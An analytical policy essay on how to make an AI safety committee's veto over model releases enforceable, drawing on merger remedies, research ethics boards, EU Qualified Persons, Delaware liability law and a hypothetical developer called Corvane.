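Suppose Corvane's committee has a binding veto and votes no on February 22, 2027, but the company launches on March 2 anyway. If Corvane sells the model through an interface, it can end access in hours. Customers would have to switch to another model, and Corvane would still hold the only copy of the weights, unless someone had stolen them. But a court could not undo what users had already done, and someone might have obtained dangerous instructions on the first day.

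If Corvane publishes the weights, a court can order it to take down its own copy, but other people may have downloaded thousands more. They can remove the safeguards, and an order against Corvane won't bind them. Illumina could divest GRAIL because it had remained a separate company, but nobody can recall published weights once others have downloaded them.

| Remedy | Model sold through an interface | Published weights |
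|---|---|---|
| Emergency injunction | Ends access quickly if the company obeys | Works only before publication |
| Daily fine | Gives the company a reason to withdraw the model | Gives little reason to act, because the company cannot retrieve the copies |
| Disgorgement | Takes back revenue from the unlawful period | May take back little, if the weights were free |
| Withdrawal | Prevents further use | Removes only the copies the company controls |
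| Personal sanctions | May deter the decision beforehand | May deter the decision beforehand |

**An emergency injunction** is a court order to stop immediately. Anyone who disobeys it is in contempt of court, which is more serious for most executives than a fine. A court could also order something less than full withdrawal, as the Commission did when it kept GRAIL separate. Corvane might have to block questions about biology, offer the model only to customers it had identified, and keep its previous model running so customers could switch back.

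Daily fines work best when the company can stop them by complying. They suit a model sold through an interface, but a law should set one large penalty for publishing a model's weights.

**Disgorgement** makes a company hand over its gains from breaking the law. Those gains would be hard to calculate, because a new model can attract customers who then buy other products, or keep customers who would otherwise have left for a rival. A law could simplify this by presuming that all revenue from the model during the unlawful period was a gain. But disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects at worst to return its gains, and might keep some of them, still has a reason to break the law.

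**Withdrawal** should extend to models derived from the forbidden one, as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act normally would.

Personal sanctions fall on the people who make the decision, but the company may pay to protect them. Two weeks before voting to close the GRAIL purchase, Illumina's board approved up to $300 million of insurance for directors and officers, at a cost of up to $100 million. The board had discussed insurance that would cover only claims about the purchase. A law that fined executives personally would therefore have to forbid the company and its insurers from paying the fine.

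### How large a fine would deter

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, would equal about 78 minutes of that revenue, and the maximum under American merger law would equal about 25 seconds. The comparison only illustrates the size of the penalties, since Anthropic obeyed the government's order in June.

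The temptation to launch early depends on how the fine compares with what the company gains by doing so. Comparing the fine with total revenue exaggerates the temptation, because the company would earn most of that money without the new model. If Corvane were as large as Anthropic and launched on March 2 instead of March 30, it would gain 28 days of sales from the new model. At $10 million a day, its fine would be at most $280 million.

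The table shows the result if the new model raises the company's revenue by 5%, 20% or 50%. The last column gives the maximum daily fine at which the expected fine would equal the profit. This assumes that half the extra revenue is profit and that the company expects to pay a third of the maximum, roughly as in the Edwards and KKR settlements.

| Rise in revenue | Extra revenue in 28 days | Maximum fine at $10 million a day | Daily maximum needed |
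|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.26 billion | $0.28 billion | $14 million |
| 20% | $1.03 billion | $0.28 billion | $55 million |
| 50% | $2.59 billion | $0.28 billion | $139 million |

The profit share and the rises in revenue are guesses, but a fine of $10 million a day is too low in every row. The expected fine has to exceed the expected profit to deter a company, so if companies usually settle for less than the maximum, the maximum must be even higher.

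A fixed sum also goes out of date quickly. A maximum of $10 million a day would have been about 66% of Anthropic's revenue a year earlier, when the company earned $1.4 billion a quarter, but only about 5% by the third quarter of 2026. A law could instead set the daily maximum at the company's entire revenue for that day, which would be enough in all three rows. Over 28 days, that maximum would total about $5.2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. This is less than the EU's merger limit of 10% of annual revenue, which would be about $6.8 billion for a company that earned $17 billion every quarter. The law would have to use current revenue, because a limit based on the previous year's revenue could be far too low for a company growing this fast.

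Even these amounts might not deter a company that expected a much larger gain. Illumina faced a fine of 10% of its revenue and closed the deal anyway. A fine that a court might impose years later would be unlikely to deter a developer that believed a month's lead would give it a lasting advantage over its rivals, or one so short of money that a missed launch would ruin it.

### How fast the order would have to come

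A fast injunction can limit the harm even if the fine has failed to deter the launch, and it also makes breaking the rule less attractive. In the middle row of the table, a launch that lasted two days would bring in about $74 million before costs, and Corvane would then have to publicly withdraw the model and explain itself to its customers.

The merger cases set a poor example for speed. If a regulator took 72 days to respond to Corvane's launch, as the Commission did with Illumina, its order would arrive on May 13, more than six weeks after the engineers had planned to finish the repairs. In August 2025, the FTC sued to stop Edwards from buying its second target, and it won an injunction the following January. Five months is tolerable in a merger case when the companies wait for the judge, but it would be far too long for a model that people were already using.

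A court could move much faster against a company that ignored a veto, because it would need to decide only whether the committee had voted no and whether the company had released the model, not whether the model was dangerous. Both facts would normally be easy to document. The statute could require a ruling within 24 hours and, like the FRONTIER Act, waive proof of irreparable harm. The committee's chair should be able to go to court without management's permission. The order should also bind the cloud companies that run the model, which could cut off access if Corvane refused to comply.

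For published weights, even a ruling within 24 hours would come too late. The law would need to require a standstill before publication, perhaps 30 days from the date the company filed its plans with the regulator and gave the committee its test results. If the committee voted no and management seemed ready to publish anyway, a court could block publication during the standstill. The FTC dropped its request for an injunction in 2021 because it assumed that Illumina would respect the standstill. A regulator trying to stop the publication of weights should get a court order rather than rely on the same assumption.

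## A binding veto in law: research ethics boards

American universities, hospitals and drug companies have worked under a legal veto for about half a century. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve researchers' plans before they can test a new drug on people or run most federally funded studies of human subjects. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) traces the requirement to a 1974 law that Congress passed after the Tuskegee study. In that study, government researchers followed hundreds of Black men, some of whom had syphilis, and did not offer the sick men penicillin after it had become the standard treatment.

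### A power to stop but not to proceed

The eCFR's *Review by institution* contains the FDA's version of the veto. Officials of a university or hospital may not let a study go ahead unless a board has approved it, though they may still reject a study that a board has approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* contains the same rule for studies that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and many other federal agencies conduct or support.

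University management can therefore cancel a study but cannot approve one without the board's approval. A board that never decides also blocks the study. OpenAI's committee may have a similar power under its contract, but the ethics board's power comes from a federal regulation, which the university and the board cannot agree to weaken.

A board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest. When a study carries more than minimal risk, a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, must meet to review it, but the member from outside the institution may be absent. To approve the study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits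 and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection Of Human Subjects*, the board can still suspend or end a study after it begins if the research breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the researcher, the institution and the federal agency. The agency must also be told about serious or continuing violations and unanticipated risks. But nobody has to tell the agency when a board refuses a study at the start.

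The rules set no deadline for the board's decision and provide no appeal to an outside body. A researcher can respond to the board's reasons for refusing, but the same board then decides again.

### How often boards refuse

Most published counts come from outside the United States, and they show few outright refusals. According to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*, an Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 studies (2.4%) between 2014 and 2018 and asked for revisions to 374. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a Thai university committee that refused 2% of clinical studies, deferred 13% and approved the rest with requests for revisions. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that the military's board rejected 19 of the 329 proposals that reached it between 2013 and 2015 (about 6%). Of the proposals it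 approved, 44% needed changes first.

The French figures suggest why the number of refusals understates the committees' power. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* collected 1,143 studies from 25 committees in 1994. The committees rejected only 16, but researchers withdrew another 48 before approval. Some probably withdrew because they expected a refusal or did not want to make the changes the committee requested. Of the studies the paper analyzed in detail, the committees approved only 31% without changes.

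At least one board has been far stricter. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* describes a board that did not approve 56 (26%) of the 215 proposals it decided over five years.

Boards often demand changes to paperwork. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews. Yet half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, although the law requires one for approval. Some members may have weighed the risks before the meeting. Still, a safety committee could likewise spend its time on the wording of a system card without asking whether the safeguards work.

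### How long review takes, and how much boards differ

In the French study, the median time to approval was 16 days for studies that needed no changes, 27 for those with minor changes and 48 for those with major ones. American boards take about as long. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* found a median of 24 days at a group of research centers, which rose to 30 after the centers introduced a separate scientific review. These figures exclude the time the plan was back with the researchers for changes.

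Corvane's committee received its test results 15 days before the planned launch. At the French committees' median pace, it would have approved a model with no problems on March 3, one day after the planned launch, and a model that needed major changes on April 4.

Boards also disagree with one another. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies that went to 35 boards at different hospitals. For the first study, 11 of 19 boards asked for no changes, while the coordinating hospital's board asked for 19 changes. The most common requests concerned readability, grammar and usage, which means much of the disagreement was about editing. An undercover test gives reason to worry about bigger disagreements.

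### The fictitious device

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how GAO investigators had invented a medical device company that had a mailbox but no premises. They wrote a plan to test a device that surgeons would implant in women after an operation, and forged a résumé and a medical license for the lead researcher. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators then sent the plan to three commercial boards.

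One research ethics board asked the applicants to rewrite their consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved their medical device study by seven votes to none. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe", but the board had never seen results from the animal tests mentioned in the study plan. It had also accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, which a quick search of the agency's database would have exposed.

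The second board asked for the animal results, and an employee later called the plan "awful". The third board rejected it unanimously, and one member described it as the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged résumé or license.

GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork, so its test does not show that a third of all boards would have approved the device. But a company with a dangerous plan would choose boards the same way. The FDA rule makes this easier because it bars officials from approving research unless "an IRB" has approved it. Read literally, the rule is satisfied even if the board that approves the research is the second or third one the company tried.

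The investigators also set up a board of their own and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for human trials involving invasive surgery. Because the trials were privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the request without registering with any agency. GAO told the company it could not help and destroyed the documents.

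HHS accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake company, which could then have applied for federal research money. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 such applications a month, and they did not check whether the information in them was true. Coast IRB stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies after the test and later closed.

### The market for approval

Since then, commercial review has grown. GAO's 2023 report defines independent boards as those with no tie to an organization that conducts or sponsors research. These boards reviewed 25% of the drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by slowing work at universities and hospitals. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021.

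Independent boards are attractive largely because they are fast. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to generalize from, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also described independent boards as efficient. Independent boards often meet weekly and pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs.

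Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client, though a faster review is not necessarily worse. Senator Warren's office (2023) said that private equity had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse. GAO's evidence does not support so strong a claim, because GAO reported the experts' concerns but did not compare the decisions of commercial and university boards. University boards also have conflicts. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who had conflicts admitted voting on the studies concerned.

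Neither the FDA nor the HHS office that also inspects research ethics boards had assessed how well the boards protect people. Each year, the FDA inspected an average of 133 of the about 2,300 boards, and the HHS office aimed for three or four routine inspections.

A deadline therefore puts pressure on the choice of board, even when nobody dares to ignore the board's decision. An AI law that let developers hire an outside safety committee would create the same market. The law could require a developer to name its committee before training begins and forbid it to switch during a review. If the developer later changed committees, the new committee should see every refusal by the old one.

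### Are the boards unconstitutional?

The boards' strongest critics object to the veto itself. In *The New Censorship*, the legal scholar Philip Hamburger (2004) argued that the federal rules violate the First Amendment because they make researchers get permission to speak. A professor may need a board's approval just to ask people about their political opinions. Printers in seventeenth-century England needed a license to publish a book, and Hamburger contended that the amendment prohibits any such system. He set aside the boards that FDA rules require and focused on the wider system that the government built by attaching conditions to research funding.

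Richard Epstein, another law professor, doubted that there was a serious constitutional problem. Hamburger (2007) set out and answered Epstein's three reasons in *“Ingenious Arguments” or a Serious Constitutional Problem?* The first was that the rules are conditions on federal grants, which a university can decline. Hamburger replied that state negligence law also pushes universities to use boards, because courts may treat board review as part of the care that researchers owe.

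Second, Epstein thought the rules covered conduct rather than speech. Hamburger pointed out that the rules define research as an investigation designed to produce "generalizable knowledge", which in practice means work that a scholar could publish. Third, Epstein considered any effect on speech incidental to protecting health and safety. Hamburger answered that boards routinely edit questionnaires and treat upsetting questions as a health risk.

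Hamburger is persuasive about interviews and surveys, where almost everything the board controls is speech. Epstein's reply is much more convincing for drug trials, where the danger comes from the drug. Hamburger wanted the Supreme Court to reconsider existing doctrine, and he did not claim that courts applying it would agree with him.

Other scholars would keep the boards but limit them. Ram, in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that courts should scrutinize rules meant to suppress the production of knowledge, but accepts that some reasons for regulating experiments are sound. Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, considers the current rule unconstitutional because it gives boards too much discretion, and thinks narrower powers would fix the problem. According to the AAUP, an association of American professors, that discretion lets board members judge for themselves how important a colleague's results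 would be and refuse permission on that basis.

A lawsuit that Idil Issak filed in June 2025 raises the issue. Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology at the University of Tennessee, wanted to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. According to The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to cultural appropriateness*, the university's board repeatedly delayed and restricted the project. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Sues University of Tennessee* (2025) calls the approval requirement a "licensing scheme". The university's *Reply in Support of Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) answers that the board reviews a project's risks and purpose, not speech. No ruling on the constitutional question appears to be public.

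Issak's original complaint did not challenge the review of medical or federally funded research, so even a complete victory for her might not affect the boards that most resemble a safety committee. A drafter could still learn from Chen's objection that a committee is easier to defend if it may refuse a release only for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than for anything it considers harmful to society.

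### Why institutions obey

Nobody seems to publish a count of institutions that went ahead with research after an ethics board refused to approve it, but institutions have good reasons to obey. The first is that they could lose federal funding. An institution must promise to follow the rules before HHS will fund its research on people, and HHS can withdraw support if the institution breaks that promise.

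Drug companies fund their own trials, so that threat means less to them. They obey because the FDA may disregard data from a trial that no board approved, which would make the trial worthless when they apply to sell the drug. Medical journals also ask authors to confirm that a board approved their study, so a researcher who skipped the review would struggle to publish the results.

Refusals also do little harm to most institutions. A large university may have hundreds of studies under way, so its president has little reason to fight the board over one of them, even though a delay upsets the professor running it.

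Waiting is much harder for a small biotechnology company with one drug, which could run out of money. It must still obey the board, because it cannot later get FDA approval for the drug without the board's approval.

### The same test for Corvane

Suppose Corvane gets most of its revenue from one flagship model, and its safety committee refuses to approve the next version before the launch on March 2. Almost none of the reasons for obeying a research ethics board would apply. Corvane's money comes from customers and investors, who do not require the committee's approval. It needs no license to sell a model in the United States, so it could ignore the committee without needing anyone else's approval later. It also does not need a journal to publish anything. And because the refusal would threaten the company's main source of revenue, the chief executive would have a strong reason to fight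 it.

A law could supply some of the missing reasons. Federal agencies could refuse to buy any model that lacked its committee's written approval, though a developer with enough private customers might accept that loss. It would be harder to avoid a rule that barred cloud companies from hosting a new frontier model for the public until they had received the approval. Corvane would then need the approval to sell the model at all, much as a drug company needs a valid trial to sell a drug. The rule would not stop a developer that owned its data centers or published its model's weights, so the law would also have to require those developers to file the approval with a regulator before release.

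No law can make a flagship model matter as little to its developer as one study among hundreds matters to a research institution. But research boards also avoid many confrontations by reviewing the plan before the experiment starts, when changes are easier to make. Corvane's committee could do the same in the autumn by approving a written plan that listed the tests, the results that would block a release and the time set aside for repairs. Management would then know which tests the model had to pass before signing contracts for March. When the results arrived on February 15, the committee would only have to compare them with limits that both sides had already seen.

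## Personal liability: the people who certify medicines

European medicines law relies on a named individual, whereas a research ethics board votes as a group and its members seldom answer personally for the result. A company cannot lawfully sell a batch of a medicine in the European Union until an expert called the Qualified Person has certified it, even though that expert is often the company's own employee.

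The role dates from 1975. According to NSF, a standards and testing organization, it was modeled on the French *pharmacien responsable*, a senior pharmacist who answered for the safety and legality of a company's medicines. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains that the role helps regulators because they can go straight to the person who released a batch if it causes trouble.

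### What the signature means

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the Qualified Person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorization require. The authorization is the license to sell the medicine and specifies how the company must make and test it. The Qualified Person certifies each batch in a register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.

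The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on batch release, requires an uncertified batch to stay at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site. The company needs safeguards, such as separate storage, to keep it out of saleable stock. Nobody could personally check everything that a certification covers, so the annex lists 21 matters that the Qualified Person may delegate, from supplier audits to test results. The Qualified Person must still make sure that this work is reliable.

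The Qualified Person has little discretion. If something unexpected happened during production, they may still certify the batch, but only if the medicine meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and effectiveness. A safety committee has a harder job, because no regulator has approved a specification for a safe model. It is fairly easy to justify punishing someone who signs without checking a batch against a written standard, but harder to justify punishing someone who misjudges how a new model will behave.

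The directive requires university study in subjects such as pharmacology, toxicology and microbiology, and European Parliament and Council rules require at least two years of practical experience. *QP Education and Qualification* reports that a long degree can shorten that period and that EU countries do not generally require an official exam.

Each country decides how to discipline Qualified Persons, using administrative measures or a professional code. The European Parliament and Council directive allows a country to suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The European QP Association knew of no code published by any authority, so it wrote its own, as *New Code of Conduct for QPs developed by EQPA* describes.

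Criminal penalties also depend on national law. Germany's Medicinal Products Act, for example, punishes putting an unsafe medicine on the market with up to three years in prison, or up to one year if the offender was only negligent. These penalties could apply to a Qualified Person who certified the batch. Nobody seems to publish a count of such prosecutions across Europe, so it is hard to tell how much the threat affects daily decisions.

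### When management wants the batch released

If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, executives cannot sign instead. They can argue, supply more evidence, or ask another Qualified Person who is entitled to certify the product. They can also replace the one who refused, but they must tell the regulator immediately if the replacement is unexpected. An AI law could easily copy this notification rule. If Corvane removed its committee's chair a week before a launch, the regulator would at least know to ask why.

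The Qualified Person can still come under pressure. The directive makes the duty to certify independent of the person's relationship with the company, but its articles on the role do not forbid the company from dismissing them. Separate EU legislation from 2019 protects whistleblowers who report breaches of medicines law, but refusing to sign is not in itself a report.

The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on November 25, 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) describes the vote as final approval. The rules should apply from 2028, according to the European Medicines Agency's timeline, *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

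The EU's pharmaceutical reform keeps the veto. Under the compromise text of March 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), the Qualified Person must still certify every batch, and companies must still report it if that person is unexpectedly replaced. The conditions for qualifying move to an annex, a change that *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says brings no "real relief" to companies.

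The main change concerns medicines that a company makes at several smaller sites under the control of a central one. The central site's Qualified Person would have to supervise, audit and periodically visit the others. The company would have to provide resources in proportion to the number of sites and how much work they do. A suspension would apply to every manufacturing license on which the person works, so a suspended person could not move to another factory. The rule on resources would also suit an AI committee, since a developer might release ten models a year while its committee stayed the same size.

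### The American quality unit

American law gives the veto to a department, the quality control unit, which FDA regulations require every drug manufacturer to have. The unit has the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, and it must review the production records before the company releases a batch. But no licensed individual has to certify the batch, and the company decides who belongs to the unit.

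A company that ships a drug without following these rules breaks federal law even if the drug turns out to be harmless, and its executives can be personally guilty. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The government did not have to prove that he knew about them. The Court reasoned that the law should put the burden on people who could find out about the danger, because the public could not protect itself.

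*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this reasoning to a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and warned the company, but the problem had continued when they inspected again. Park said he had relied on subordinates to deal with it. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Executives can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

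Park paid a fine of only $250, but the offense can carry up to a year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated.

Applying the *Park* rule to AI would have the awkward effect of increasing committee members' criminal exposure as their committee's power increased. A member with a veto could not claim that she had no power to stop the release, as a member of an advisory committee could. A law could avoid this by applying the rule only to executives who release a model without the committee's approval. Those executives could not escape punishment by claiming that nobody had told them about the committee's vote.

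### A quality manager who lost the argument

In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to fix problems at its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, after an FDA warning. According to her later lawsuit, she found serious failures, including mix-ups between drugs, and recommended that the company stop shipping from the factory. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The company made her redundant in 2003, and she took her concerns to the FDA.

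Federal officials seized two of the factory's products in 2005. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary pleaded guilty to shipping adulterated drugs, and the company paid $750 million in criminal and civil penalties. Eckard received about $96 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. No executive appears to have faced charges.

Throughout this period, the factory had a quality unit with legal authority to reject drugs. That authority did not help Eckard, because she had come from outside the factory and its own staff could keep approving batches. The penalty was large, but it came eight years after her recommendation. She could collect her reward only because government health programs had paid for the drugs, so a committee member at an AI developer might have no similar claim.

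Quality staff who go along with management risk prosecution instead. The Peanut Corporation of America's products caused a deadly salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009, and the quality assurance manager at one of its plants received five years in prison for obstructing the investigation. The company's chief executive received 28 years.

### Directors, employees and outside experts

No comparable law requires anyone to certify an AI model, so a safety committee member's liability depends largely on ordinary corporate and injury law. The answers below depend on the member's position and are based on Delaware law, under which many large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated.

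Directors have the most protection. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors who made a decision acted in good faith, on reasonable information and in what they believed were the company's interests. If a committee of Corvane's directors blocked a model that later proved safe, investors who sued over the lost sales would probably lose unless they showed that the directors had a conflict of interest or hardly looked at the evidence.

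Even if the directors were careless, they might owe no damages, because since 1986 Delaware has let a company's charter eliminate damages for directors who breach their duty of care. Such a clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. It also limits only what directors owe to the company and its stockholders, so it would not stop a lawsuit by someone injured by a model.

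Stockholders can get around the clause by alleging a failure of oversight. The *Caremark* decision of 1996 held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning about legal violations. Later cases added that directors must not consciously ignore the warnings this system produces. Delaware courts treat such failures as disloyalty, which the charter cannot excuse. But the *Caremark* judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

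*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that plaintiffs can at least get past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit proceed because the board apparently had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must report problems. Food safety was essential to the company because it sold only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

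A safety committee therefore helps protect the other directors, since its existence is evidence that the board tried to oversee the danger. But its memos can also become evidence against them. If Corvane's board received the February 19 warning and ignored it, the directors could not claim that they hadn't known.

Oversight claims, however, usually concern violations of law, and courts have been reluctant to extend them to bad business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a lawsuit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages because the suit largely challenged their judgment of business risk. Releasing a dangerous model may break no law, so a board might defend the release as a business judgment too. A statute that made the committee's veto binding would weaken that defense.

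Employees have less protection in theory. Since 2022, a Delaware company's charter can shield certain senior officers from damages for carelessness, but only in lawsuits that stockholders bring for themselves, not on the company's behalf. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a duty of oversight within their own area. A chief safety officer who hid a serious warning could therefore face an oversight claim even without sitting on the board.

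Injured people can sue an employee who personally took part in a negligent decision, but they usually sue the employer, which is also responsible and has more money. For most employees on a safety committee, losing a job or stock options is probably a more immediate worry than a lawsuit.

The charter clause does not cover outside experts, whose duties to the company depend mainly on their contracts. A person harmed by the model would first have to show that the expert owed a duty to people outside the company. American courts sometimes recognize such a duty when someone agrees to perform a safety check that others depend on, but it is uncertain whether they would do so for AI evaluations. An expert without an employer to pay legal costs might refuse to join a committee because of that uncertainty alone.

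### Why a cautious member says no

Approving a harmful model can create identifiable victims with large claims, whereas blocking a safe one mainly reduces the company's sales. The business judgment rule makes it hard for investors to recover that loss from a director, and customers who would have benefited from the model usually have no claim. Legal liability therefore pushes committee members toward blocking, while pay and promotion push employees toward approval.

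An example shows how these pressures combine. Suppose releasing a harmful model would cost the public $2 billion, and delaying a safe one would cost $100 million in total. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 5%. But the committee member considers her own losses. If she approves a harmful model, she loses $100,000 through damage to her career and may also owe $2 million in damages. If she blocks a safe one, her employer cuts her bonus by $20,000. Insurance would reduce what she pays in damages and legal costs to $100,000, and strong job protection would reduce her loss from blocking a safe model to $5,000.

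| Rule | Her loss if she approves a harmful model | Her loss if she blocks a safe model | She blocks if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for carelessness | $2.1 million | $20,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, with indemnity and insurance | $200,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Good-faith immunity, or liability only for willful misconduct | $100,000 | $20,000 | 17% |
| Good-faith immunity and job protection | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5% |

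The last column is her loss from blocking divided by the sum of both losses. The amounts are invented, so the last row's close match to the 5% benchmark doesn't show that this combination is exactly right. If she held large stock options, she might approve much riskier models. But the direction of each effect depends little on the exact amounts. Liability for carelessness makes a member block almost anything doubtful, and immunity alone leaves her employer's pressure in place.

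The third row applies to an honest member who has read the test results. A member who knowingly hid a danger could still owe damages under either version of the rule.

### Indemnity, insurance and immunity

Indemnity is a promise by the company to pay a member's legal costs and damages. Delaware allows it for directors, officers, employees and agents who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a lawsuit on the company's behalf, though, the company can generally pay only the member's legal costs. Corvane's promise might also be worth little if a catastrophe bankrupted the company, and a member dismissed by management might have to fight for payment. A member's contract should therefore require the company to pay legal costs as they arise.

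Insurance can pay when the company cannot, as it might have for Illumina's directors. But an insurer may exclude the risks that worry the committee, or offer coverage far below the possible damages. Neither insurance nor payment by the company prevents years of litigation.

Immunity removes the claim altogether, but whom it protects depends on the legal test. A good-faith test can deny protection to a committee member who consciously ignores her duties, for example by approving every model without opening the test results. A willful misconduct test may protect her, because she did not intend any harm.

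### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the willful misconduct test for licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator would be immune from federal and state claims for losses connected with a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. It would need to have held a license at the time, but would not have to show that it acted in good faith.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct, which requires more than recklessness, from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

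The victim would have to prove all this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The evaluator could first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and she could not demand its documents until the judge had ruled on any such request. An evaluator that had followed the bill's requirements and the regulator's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

If Corvane's evaluator skipped a required test and missed the flaw in the biological safeguards, and people died as a result, their families could not win damages from the evaluator by proving that it was lazy. If the model instead helped someone carry out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in losses but no injuries, the victims could not win damages from the evaluator even if it had lied. In both cases they could still try to sue Corvane, because the immunity covers only the evaluator.

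An evaluator with so little to lose may stop being careful. The risk is greater because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and could shop for a lenient one, as companies can among commercial ethics boards.

The bill relies on licensing to counter this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator had verified posed an unacceptable catastrophic risk. The evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This gives evaluators a reason to record the problems they find. But the sanction works only if officials notice the failure, and they may not notice it until after an accident.

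Few evaluators could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and full liability might drive careful firms with assets to protect out of the market, leaving it to firms with little to lose. Some immunity is therefore reasonable, but the bill gives more than these problems justify. It could protect only evaluators that had performed the required tests, and make the others liable up to the amount of a compulsory insurance policy.

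The immunity also appears to protect mistaken approvals better than mistaken warnings. If an evaluator wrongly reported an imminent danger and the government delayed Corvane's launch, Corvane could sue the evaluator for breach of contract or negligence. The immunity might not cover that claim, because Corvane's lost sales would not have resulted from a catastrophe. Section 10A gives auditors almost the opposite protection, since it shields the conclusions in their reports to the SEC.

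Another weakness is that the immunity names the evaluating organization but not the person who signs its reports. That person, the lead partner or an equivalent official, must certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, much as a Qualified Person certifies a batch. A court might extend the immunity to the signer, but a careful professional would not want to depend on that.

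A safety committee needs a different clause, which should name individual members, whether directors, employees or outside experts, and protect them whether they vote for or against a release. To qualify, a member would have to vote in good faith, disclose any conflict of interest, read the test results and record her reasons. These conditions are easier to check than whether her prediction was right. The company would remain liable to anyone the model harmed, and could not recover those damages from a protected member.

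The chair could also sign a certificate for each release, stating that the committee had received every result required by the test plan it approved in advance. The chair could face personal penalties for a false certificate, as a Qualified Person can for a false entry in the register, but not for an honest misjudgment about the model.

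## Delaying alone or together: OpenAI's Astra releases in 2026

A company may lose customers if it delays a model while its rivals launch, and safety committee members know this even when they have full legal protection. OpenAI took that risk in the second half of 2026, when it delayed one model in its Astra line and withheld another.

### From August to November

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Its largest planned training run was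 still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28.

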